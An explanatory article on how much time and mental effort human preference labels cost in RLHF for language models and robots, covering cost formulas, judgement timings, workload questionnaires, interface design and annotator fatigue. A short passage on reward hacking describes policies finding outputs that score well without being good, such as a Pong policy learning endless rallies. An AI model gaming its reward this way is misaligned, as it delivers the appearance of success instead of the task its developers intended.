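# What human preference feedback costs in time and mental effort when training language models and robots

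## How preference feedback trains a system, and why human judgements are scarce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to simulated and physical robots. The usual judgement is a preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two outputs, such as two answers to one question or two short clips of a robot moving. That person, the annotator, may be a paid contractor, a subject expert or the user of the robot. One recorded judgement is a label. Training can require from several hundred to many thousands of labels, and each one takes someone's time and attention.

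Developers turn to human judgements when nobody can write the goal down precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer who tries to express such a task as a formula over the robot's sensor readings will often get only an approximation, and a system can score well on the approximation while doing the task badly. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this is hard when the machine has many joints and looks nothing like a human body. Judging takes less effort. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core intuition of the field is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

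### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a reward, a number for how well it did. It then shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. In RLHF, a second model learns from human choices and supplies the reward.

The policy, which is the system being trained, produces two outputs, and an annotator picks one. Developers collect many of these choices and fit a reward model to them, which gives each output a single number. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the outputs that people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The policy then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People take no part in this last stage, which is why the method saves human time.

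The standard recipe for language models comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model further, using the reward model's scores for 256,000 outputs.

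### From choices to rewards

A choice between two outputs contains no number, so developers need a rule that connects choices to rewards. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It is still the common choice according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If output A has reward a and output B has reward b, the probability that a person prefers A is

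P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Lambert points out that only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both does not change the probabilities. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the chance that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 1 / 1.37, which is 73%, leaving 27% for B. The chance that A is preferred is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when A's is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

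To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, working from people's known choices to the rewards. For each label, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice, and they adjust the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the adjustment widens the gap slightly. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and a stronger adjustment narrows the gap. People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

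### Why people cannot score every output

Developers could in principle leave out the reward model and have people score each output as the policy produces it. Christiano and colleagues ruled this out as impractical because reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They set out to cut the feedback required by several orders of magnitude. In their experiments on Atari video games, each run lasted 50 million timesteps at 15 per second, or about 930 hours of play. An annotator watching eight hours a day would need almost four months to see one run.

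Scoring every output by hand would take a more manageable amount of time for text. At one minute per output, InstructGPT's 256,000 outputs would take about 4,300 annotator-hours (hours of one annotator's working time), or a little over 100 hours for each of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors. However, the policy updated after every 512 outputs, so training would have stopped about 500 times to wait for people. The next run would have needed new scores, because a score for one policy's output serves only that run. OpenAI instead used human labels to train one reward model, which can serve many runs, and used it to train policies of three sizes.

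Later systems produce even more outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each step of its first reinforcement learning stage used 512 outputs. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps with mostly the same settings, which would make about 870,000 outputs at that batch size. Simple programs could score many of these, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. No such check exists for much of what people want from a language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot, none of which has a correct answer. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests like this, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well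 without being good. DeepSeek also used another of its models, instead of people, to judge the 66,000 pairs used to train the reward model for helpfulness.

Reward hacking is also a reason to keep collecting labels throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, performance was poor. The policy moved on to situations that the labels did not cover, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Language models have a similar problem. Lambert reports a working assumption that the best labels are on-policy, meaning that they concern outputs of the model being trained or a close relative, but he concedes that the evidence for this is not well documented. He also notes that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is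 unknown, so the public figures on human time come largely from research papers, some of them several years old.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to show that human comparisons could train large neural networks with a tolerable amount of human time. An annotator saw two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and could choose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The team recorded a tie as an even split and discarded the "can't tell" answers. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over the average query. They answered 700 queries for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time per experiment.

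In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The abstract of the paper's conference version has a lower figure, about 0.1%. The Atari settings work out to 0.55% of a run, since 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips contain 275,000 timesteps.

On the robot tasks, 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as answers from a program that knew the true reward. They were better than the program's on one task, where the instructions told people to favour a robot standing upright. The Atari results were more mixed. Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer perfect labels, and on the game Qbert the policy never got past the first level. The team suspected that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors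 and an uneven pace of work hurt the results. The evidence for these comparisons is thin because each human-feedback result is a single run and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the human feedback consisted of about 900 answers given in less than an hour, while the policy gained about 70 hours of experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and considered the resulting backflip less elegant.

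Much of the saving in human effort came from asking for comparisons, which people gave more consistently than numerical scores. Comparisons can also be faster. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) later reported an experiment with paintings in which a comparison took 10.7 seconds per item on average and a direct rating took 27.3 seconds. The sample was tiny, and the advantage depends on how many comparisons each painting needs. The estimated saving in total time was 61% with five comparisons per painting and 21% with ten. A comparison is quick partly because it conveys little information. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), it carries at most one bit, so an annotator supplies a few hundred bits an hour.

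The length of the clips was also a compromise. A single frame often leaves out what a person needs to know, such as which way the robot is moving, and Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Annotators did not judge very short clips much faster than longer ones, because they first had to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per clip but less useful per frame, so extra footage brought a shrinking return on the annotator's time. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to rise in proportion to clip length.

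Earlier researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, using less than ten times as much human time.

They concluded that further cuts in the number of labels would gain little. Five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Three members of the same team, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), were less satisfied. In *Learning through human feedback*, a post for DeepMind, they wrote that reviewing several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was still too much for real-world problems. The two views are compatible because almost anyone can judge a one-second clip of a simulated robot for minimum wage, but few other judgements are as quick or as cheap.

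### The two cost formulas

The number of annotator-hours that a project needs is

H = N × k × t / u

Here N is the number of comparisons that training requires, k is the number of annotators who judge each one, t is the time one judgement takes in hours, and u is the usable share, the fraction of the collected comparisons that survive quality checks. The cost in money follows from the hours:

Money = H × w + F

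where w is the hourly price of an annotator and F is the fixed cost of writing instructions, screening annotators and building tools.

For one of the 2017 robot tasks, with N = 700, one annotator per comparison, 4 seconds per answer and no discarded answers, H is about 47 minutes. A modest text project with 10,000 comparisons, three annotators per comparison, one minute per judgement and a usable share of 84% needs about 595 annotator-hours.

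InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily in what they teach the reward model, and the model overfitted when OpenAI treated them as separate examples. OpenAI therefore grouped all the comparisons from a prompt into one training item.

Quality control raises k. Wang and colleagues required three to five annotators for each of more than 40,000 samples and kept the three judgements that agreed best. The discarded judgements count towards k because the project collected them deliberately. The usable share accounts for whole samples that are dropped, for instance because an annotator marked both responses as invalid or even the three closest judgements were too far apart. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports collecting 972 judgements and keeping 821 after removing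 incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour, which gives a usable share of 84%. This share can be much lower early in a project. Lambert expects buyers to discard more of a data vendor's first batches, while the two sides are still agreeing on what they want.

The time per judgement, t, ranges from a few seconds for a robot clip to about seven minutes for a pair of long answers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Published timings often leave out breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, excludes idle pauses of more than 30 seconds from its average of just under a minute. Where annotators earn an hourly wage, such timings give a lower bound on the hours a project pays for.

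The fixed cost F is easy to overlook, and the $36 for an Atari game omits it. InstructGPT's contractors took a screening test and went through onboarding, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even the Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

These formulas have no symbol for cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Cognitive load affects t, because people take longer over harder judgements, and u, because confused or tired people give more answers that a project has to discard. It is also a burden in itself. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey, 18 found the work enjoyable and engaging, but six agreed that it was repetitive. A person who teaches a robot at home may be unpaid, in which case w is zero and the money formula leaves out their effort.

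## How long one judgement of text takes

Contractors judged a pair of robot clips in 3 to 5 seconds in the 2017 experiments. Text takes longer because people have to read it first. To compare two answers, an annotator reads the prompt, reads both answers, finds the differences between them, checks any facts that matter, decides, and records the choice. A simple model groups these steps into three terms:

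t = (words read) / (reading speed) + checking time + decision time

Time spent finding differences counts toward the first term when the annotator rereads a passage, and toward the last term when the annotator weighs one strength against another. Recording the choice usually takes one click, so the model includes it in the decision.

### Working through the model

Reading speed is the best-measured part of how long a judgement takes. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300.

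Decision time must be estimated from a rougher source. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, timed online workers who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, or about 100 words, which an average reader covers in 25 seconds. Workers took 54.3 seconds per excerpt in a set with seven questions and 72.2 seconds in a set with nine. After subtracting reading time, this works out to 4 to 5 seconds per question. Choosing a theme is easier than weighing two good answers, so 5 seconds is a low estimate for a comparison.

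The table applies these figures to a short and a long pair of answers, each with a 50-word prompt. The fact-checking rows are based on the assumption that the annotator looks up one fact per 100 words of answer and spends 30 seconds on each.

| | Two 100-word answers | Two 800-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Words read | 250 | 1,650 |
| Reading time | 63 s | 416 s |
| Decision time | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total without fact-checking | 68 s | 421 s |
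| Fact-checking | 60 s | 480 s |
| Total with fact-checking | 128 s | 901 s |

Judging the short pair takes about one minute without checks and two minutes with them. The long pair takes seven minutes without checks and fifteen with them. Reading the long pair takes a fast reader 5.5 minutes and a slow one 9.4 minutes. Rereading a quarter of both long answers adds 100 seconds. An interface can split the answers into separate claims to try to make them faster to search.

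The model assumes that annotators read everything once. Real annotators can skim, or stop when they find an obvious mistake in one answer, so a measured time far below the estimate suggests that they did not read all of the text.

### How researchers time annotators

Most timings come from the labelling interface, which logs when a pair appears and when the annotator submits a choice. The recorded time includes any breaks the annotator takes in between, so researchers delete the longest records. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* drops any record that lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the records) from the median. For example, if the median is 7 minutes and the middle half runs from 5 to 9 minutes, the range is 4 minutes and everything above 13 minutes is dropped.

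A simpler method is to exclude every record above a fixed time limit. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal documents and excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from their time calculation. The longest was 3,244 minutes (54 hours), and nobody spent that long on one document. Any such limit may also remove some difficult cases that really did take the annotator a long time, which would lower the average.

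Researchers without a log can estimate the time per label by dividing the total time by the number of labels. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each spent about six hours marking model answers as right or wrong against a known solution. Together they produced 10,800 labels, or one about every 6 seconds per student. Labelling can be this fast when the annotator has an answer key and only one answer to look at.

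The median time describes a typical judgement, but a budget based on it can be too low because slow judgements pull up the mean, which determines total hours. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Multiplying these medians by the 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores gives about 170 hours. The logged total was 242 hours and 15 minutes, 42% more, even without the 56 longest records. The mean over both tasks was 4.8 minutes, higher than either median.

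Time per judgement also leaves out the other parts of the task. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, each worker normally labelled 20 excerpts. Across all groups, workers averaged about 75 seconds per excerpt, or 25 minutes for the set, but spent an average of 35 minutes on the whole task. The instructions, two comprehension questions and a closing survey probably account for most of the other 10 minutes.

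*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45.2 seconds per comparison for a group of five annotators, who first attended a two-hour training session and practised on 100 examples. If they practised at the same speed, each annotator spent over three hours on training, enough time for about 260 comparisons. The 45-second figure is rough because the study is small, but a project that needs only a few hundred labels from each person could easily spend as much time on training as on labelling.

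These timings also leave out the time annotators spend waiting for work, which buyers do not pay for under some contracts. An article on the Turkish news site bianet quotes a contractor who spent hours refreshing her screen looking for an unclaimed task and could not bill for that time. The same article reports that the labelling company Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in April 2026 over complaints that included unpaid queue time.

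### Comparisons and ratings

People in the art experiment compared paintings much faster than they rated them, but that advantage does not carry over to every task. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight participants judge how well captions matched images. Participants answered ten questions in each of three formats:

- Rating one caption from 1 to 5 took 10.16 seconds on average.
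- Choosing the better match from two different images with their captions took 9.45 seconds.
- Choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.52 seconds.

Minni and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant, although their abstract describes comparisons as faster. The individual times support the more cautious reading. With two different images, five participants were faster at comparing and three were slower. With two captions for one image, four were faster and four were slower. The slowest participant took 18 seconds per rating, the next slowest took 14, and the rest took far less. Without the slowest participant, the advantage of comparing different images shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 seconds, and comparing captions for the same image becomes slightly slower than rating.

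Minni and colleagues' explanation is that a comparison requires about twice as much reading as a rating. They contrast their result with the art experiment (27 seconds per rating, 10 per comparison) and conclude that comparisons save more time when a judgement needs more thought. The art figures come from *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, which shares two authors with the caption study. They are averages over five people, after the team excluded two others for giving constant responses. The gap was wider for paintings of recognisable scenes (7.5 seconds to compare, 29.2 to rate) than for abstract paintings (13.9 and 25.3 seconds).

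Looking at a second painting takes little time. With long answers, the extra reading would cancel much of the speed advantage of comparing over rating. A person needs about 200 seconds to read one 800-word answer and 400 seconds to read two, so a comparison would be faster than a single rating only if choosing a number took over three minutes longer than choosing the better answer. However, a comparison covers two answers, and a person who rated both would also have to read both.

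The lawyers' timings are a fairer test because both methods involved the same amount of reading. For each task, a lawyer received three documents and either scored each one against a rubric or compared the three possible pairs. A comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score, so the extra time went into applying the rubric's criteria. A single overall rating would probably have been quicker than a rubric score, so these timings do not show how comparisons and simple ratings differ in speed.

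The lawyers may not have read closely, because 1.92 minutes is enough for only 457 words at 238 words per minute, and a legal analysis can easily be longer. Yang and colleagues tested whether the lawyers were favouring longer documents. They rewrote the weaker document in each pair to make it the longer of the two, and lawyers from the original group judged 300 of these altered pairs. The results suggest that about two thirds of the lawyers' original tendency to pick the better document was associated with its length. This estimate assumes that extra length helps a document as much as reduced length hurts it. Length may also reflect real quality, since careful legal work often covers more cases. Still, Yang and colleagues accept that some of the time saved may have come from favouring longer documents.

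### Feedback on text spans

Reading takes up so much of a long judgement that asking annotators for more than a choice may add little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025) tested this with difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. A language model wrote two long answers to each question, and annotators also skimmed the document the answers were based on.

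A plain A/B choice took 419 seconds. Annotators took 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also highlighted the parts of the text they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. The paper attributes the small difference to the fact that annotators already had to read closely and form reasons for their preference to make the A/B choice.

The extra 36 seconds looks very short for the work involved. Annotators marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked spans per answer, or about ten spans per pair, and ticked about four reasons for each span. That leaves only 3.5 seconds for each span and its reasons, so annotators probably did much of the marking while they read. The highlights may also have made the final choice faster. The 9% increase may not hold for shorter or easier texts, where annotators have less reading time in which to do the marking.

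The longer task also produced more training data. The language model rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked span at a time. Each step gives a training pair in which the edited version is preferred to the one before it. Two answers with an average of 4.7 disliked spans each give 9.4 pairs, and the annotator's own A/B choice brings the total to 10.4. The plain task gives one pair. The longer task took 44 seconds per pair, and the plain task took 419.

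These 10.4 pairs are not 10.4 independent human judgements. The annotator made only one comparison. For the other pairs, the method assumes that the edit improved the answer, and nobody checked. According to the paper, some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them, because a half-edited answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose. The pairs also overlap, since each intermediate version wins one pair and loses the next, and most of the text stays the same. All of them depend on one person's reading of one prompt, so a misunderstanding of the question can affect every pair.

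The training results show how little the number of pairs mattered. The team compared the trained models on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a larger gap means a higher chance of winning. Human judges compared the models' answers, with these results:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A/B choices | 277 | 1465 |
| A sample of the step-by-step edits | 277 | 1620 |
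| All step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

By the usual Elo formula, the 155-point gap between the first two models means the second should win about 71% of comparisons. The 14-point gap between the last two corresponds to a win rate of 52%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the kind of pair used, and using nearly five times as many pairs added very little. The paper warns against simply counting pairs.

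The scores are also uncertain because they rest on only 263 human comparisons over 40 prompts. Still, they suggest that when people already spend seven minutes on a pair, another half a minute can yield about ten specific comments that a model can use.

### Code, expert documents and agents

Comparing long answers takes much longer than comparing captions. The last column shows how many words an average person reads in the measured time.

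| Outputs compared | Time per comparison | Equivalent reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two captions for one image | 9.5 s | 38 words | Minni and colleagues |
| Two language model outputs | 45.2 s | 179 words | *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* |
| Two legal documents | 1.92 min (median) | 457 words | Yang and colleagues |
| Two long answers based on a source document | 419 s | 1,662 words | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |

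The long answers took 44 times as long as the captions. These studies used different people, tasks and timing rules, so the table shows the range of t but does not isolate the effect of length. Each legal document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so the lawyer had already seen both documents by the third. This lowered the legal figure, but most training data would not repeat documents in this way. A project that shows a new pair every time should expect judgements to take longer.

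Few measurements exist of how long it takes to judge code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences from 73 programmers on 2,944 pairs of Python solutions, with three judgements per pair. Each extra minute per judgement would add 147 annotator-hours to a dataset of this size. The task left out some of the hardest steps. The interface told the programmers how the two solutions differed, for example that one had minimal comments and the other extensive ones. The differences were also meant to be matters of taste that did not affect correctness.

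Annotators who compare code for other purposes often have to find the differences and judge correctness themselves. They may need to trace the logic or run the program, and a reading speed measured on prose is a poor guide to how long either takes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes its code comparisons as demanding because annotators had to understand the code, compare responses that were often long, and judge them on seven dimensions from the point of view of an imagined user. Prompts with personal requirements were harder still because they and their responses tended to be longer.

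The evidence is weakest for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. If two agents each left a 10,000-word record of their work, reading both once would take an annotator 84 minutes, not counting the time needed to check whether the steps had worked. Judging only the finished products would be faster, but the annotator could miss a harmful or careless step.

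No measured times for human judgements of long agent tasks appear to be public. The remaining evidence is workers' accounts, which cover AI training work in general and mostly describe how much time workers were allowed. The contractor in the bianet article, a communications expert on a project for a leading AI company, said the client sharply cut the time allotted to each task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. Under such a rule, logged times would partly reflect the client's limit, and a careful annotator who needed longer would have to rush or work unpaid.

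## How mental effort is measured, and what it does to the answers

Comparing two answers takes mental effort as well as time. Two pairs of answers can each take two minutes to judge, even if one needs little thought and the other needs full concentration. High mental effort can also affect the training data, because an overloaded annotator may skip text, forget what the first answer contained, or fall back on a rule of thumb such as picking the longer answer.

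### Why comparing two long texts is hard

People can look at two paintings almost at once, but they have to read two texts one after the other, so the annotator has to remember the first answer while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annotator then looks for the parts of the two answers that cover the same point, often going back and forth between them, forms a preference about each difference, and combines those preferences into one choice.

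Matching the parts of two answers quickly gets harder as the answers get longer. Two five-sentence answers have 25 possible sentence pairs between them, and two 20-sentence answers have 400. Annotators don't check every pair, but they need to remember roughly where each point came up.

Combining the preferences is hard because the answers often differ in ways that are difficult to compare. For example, one answer about back pain might give a wrong dose, while the other is accurate but doesn't mention when to see a doctor. The annotator has to weigh the omission against the error, and the instructions may not cover how to do that.

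### Asking people how hard they worked

The simplest way to measure effort is to ask. NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, asks people to rate a task on six scales after they finish it. The questions, which *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reproduces, cover:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or how rushed the pace was
- performance, or how successful the person was
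- effort, or how hard the person had to work to perform that well
- frustration, which includes feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed

Researchers combine the six ratings into either a raw or a weighted score. The raw score is the plain average. For the weighted score, each person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, divided by 15. *Just Like This* (2026) uses the raw score because it correlates closely with the weighted one and is more common in recent work.

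A study of medical answers shows how much a single score can hide. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, hired six physicians to rate answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with six sentences sampled from each answer. At the end they filled in a questionnaire modelled on NASA-TLX, with these average ratings out of 7:

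| Scale | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 | +0.83 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 | +0.66 |
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 | +0.50 |
| Performance | 6.00 | 6.33 | +0.33 |
| Temporal demand | 3.83 | 3.50 | −0.33 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

Here a high performance rating means that the physicians felt successful, so it must be subtracted from 8 before it can count as workload. The raw scores are then almost equal, at 3.33 and 3.39. Yet the physicians found the sentence ratings more mentally demanding and less frustrating. The standard form avoids this subtraction by running the performance scale from perfect to failure, but this can confuse people. *Connecting the Dots* added a note to remind participants which end was which.

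Ratings like these are also imprecise. With six people, the half-point gap in mental demand is a total of three points, so one or two physicians could account for it. The physicians rated physical demand almost as high as mental demand, which is odd for desk work and suggests that people interpret the scales loosely. A questionnaire at the end of a project depends on memory and cannot show which judgements were hard.

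Annotators may also give answers they think will please their employer. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six in-house annotators at Google a tool for highlighting words in the texts. All six said the tool was useful, but one of them never highlighted anything. The team suspected that annotators may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. The same worry could lead annotators to understate their workload.

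### Measuring effort without asking

Response time is the easiest alternative because labelling interfaces already record it, but it includes reading and clicking as well as thinking. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took an average of 239.3 seconds to rate a whole answer and 459.8 seconds to rate one sentence by sentence. Sentence-level rating took 92% longer, but physicians made as many as 18 ratings per answer instead of three, so the time per rating fell from about 80 seconds to 26.

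In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters took longer to give low scores than high ones. Raters who gave a low score also had to point out specific problems, which takes time however easy the decision was. But even among the better scores, which did not require this step, lower scores took longer, so some of the extra time probably went into thinking.

Performance on a second task measures how much attention the main task leaves free. An annotator might press a key whenever a tone sounds while comparing two answers. Slow or missed responses suggest that the comparison is taking up most of the annotator's attention. But the tones also take attention away from the comparison, so the method suits a laboratory study better than a project that needs good labels.

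Eye tracking uses a camera to record where a person looks and for how long. It could show which sentences an annotator skipped and how often they looked from one answer to the other. But a long look at a sentence can mean interest, difficulty or a wandering mind. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. The equipment needs careful set-up, which is hard to arrange for contractors who work from home.

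The interface can also log how often annotators change their minds. Gooding and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between the number of times annotators changed their top choice and how well they agreed with each other. They interpret these changes as a sign of uncertainty. Logging them takes no extra effort from the annotator, but it doesn't capture hesitation before the first click.

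Researchers can also compare people's early and late work in a session to look for a decline. A decline is hard to interpret, because the later items may be more difficult or the annotators may have lost interest without being tired.

### An interface that does some of the matching

Shi and colleagues built an interface, DxHF, that does part of the mental work of comparing two answers. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter text. Lines with keyword labels connect similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the original answers in full.

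The team tested DxHF on 160 crowdworkers, who each made five comparisons with it and five with a plain side-by-side display. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label, which Shi and colleagues describe as the most popular vote.

Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, from 61.6% with the plain display to 66.3% with DxHF. The paper reports this gain as "4.7%" and rounds it to 5% in the abstract, but the relative increase is 7.6%. The gain was 6.4 points among "less certain" participants, a group that included everyone who gave less than the highest certainty rating (138 of the 160 participants).

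Each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, an increase of at least a tenth. Shi and colleagues show the average times for the two displays only in a chart, but they state that 95% of judgements took under 200 seconds. The average judgement must have taken less than three minutes, because a session of about 30 minutes included ten comparisons, two tutorials and a questionnaire.

A gain of 4.7 points means one more match with the dataset for every 21 judgements, which together take about six extra minutes. Asking more people can produce a similar gain but takes more labour. If three annotators were each right 61.6% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority choice would be right 67.1% of the time, with three times the labour. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so the gain would probably be smaller. Gooding and colleagues cite a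 measurement from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summaries, where taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Stiennon's team still collected about one judgement per comparison because it prioritised the number of labels.

DxHF's accuracy figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels, which are themselves crowdworkers' choices. Gooding and colleagues note that Anthropic found poor average agreement between its crowdworkers and its own researchers, so a closer match with the dataset is not necessarily a better judgement. The test also used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues excluded pairs that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the study does not show whether DxHF helps with either.

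The results include no workload ratings, so the evidence on mental effort comes from participants' comments. One wrote that DxHF highlighted things they otherwise had to pick out in their head. Others found the extra information distracting on simple questions. Another warned that analysing claims separately can obscure the overall impression. Shi and colleagues accept that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence.

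In a follow-up, 36 new participants made three comparisons with each of three versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links between claims | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | about 63% | 3.81 |

The usefulness ratings differed significantly. The accuracy figures are much less informative because each is based on only 108 judgements. The full version produced one more correct judgement than the version without links, and about four more than the version without shading.

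### Asking the same person again

Asking annotators to judge the same pairs twice can show whether they were sure of their choices, which comparing their choices with other people's cannot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with only one answer in each pair drawing on personal information about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

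They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Agreement depended on how strong the first preference was:

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

The second rate is close to 50%, but random answers would match less often than that, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change. The sample is too small to show how much the strength of a preference matters. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

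Because of this gap, the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their modelling experiments, which left 291 of the 821 judgements that had passed quality checks. Inconsistency can therefore lead a project to discard labels it has already paid for, and can reduce what the reward model learns from each label that remains.

The repeat test cannot show why people changed their minds. Some may have read carelessly on one of the two days, while others may have read carefully both times and seen little difference in quality between the two answers.

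### Fatigue

The clearest measured decline comes from a labelling project that lasted for weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa:

kappa = (P − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

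Here P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label, and c is the number of labels available. Kappa is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing labels at random.

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means agreement between pairs of annotators fell from 94% to 68%. The tweets do not seem to have become harder, since neither their length nor how certain it was that they were in Setswana had a meaningful effect on agreement.

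Abdulmumin and colleagues also found signs of what they call autopilot labelling, in which an annotator repeats the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But if the positive, negative and neutral labels in the final dataset came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix of tweets could account for much of the increase.

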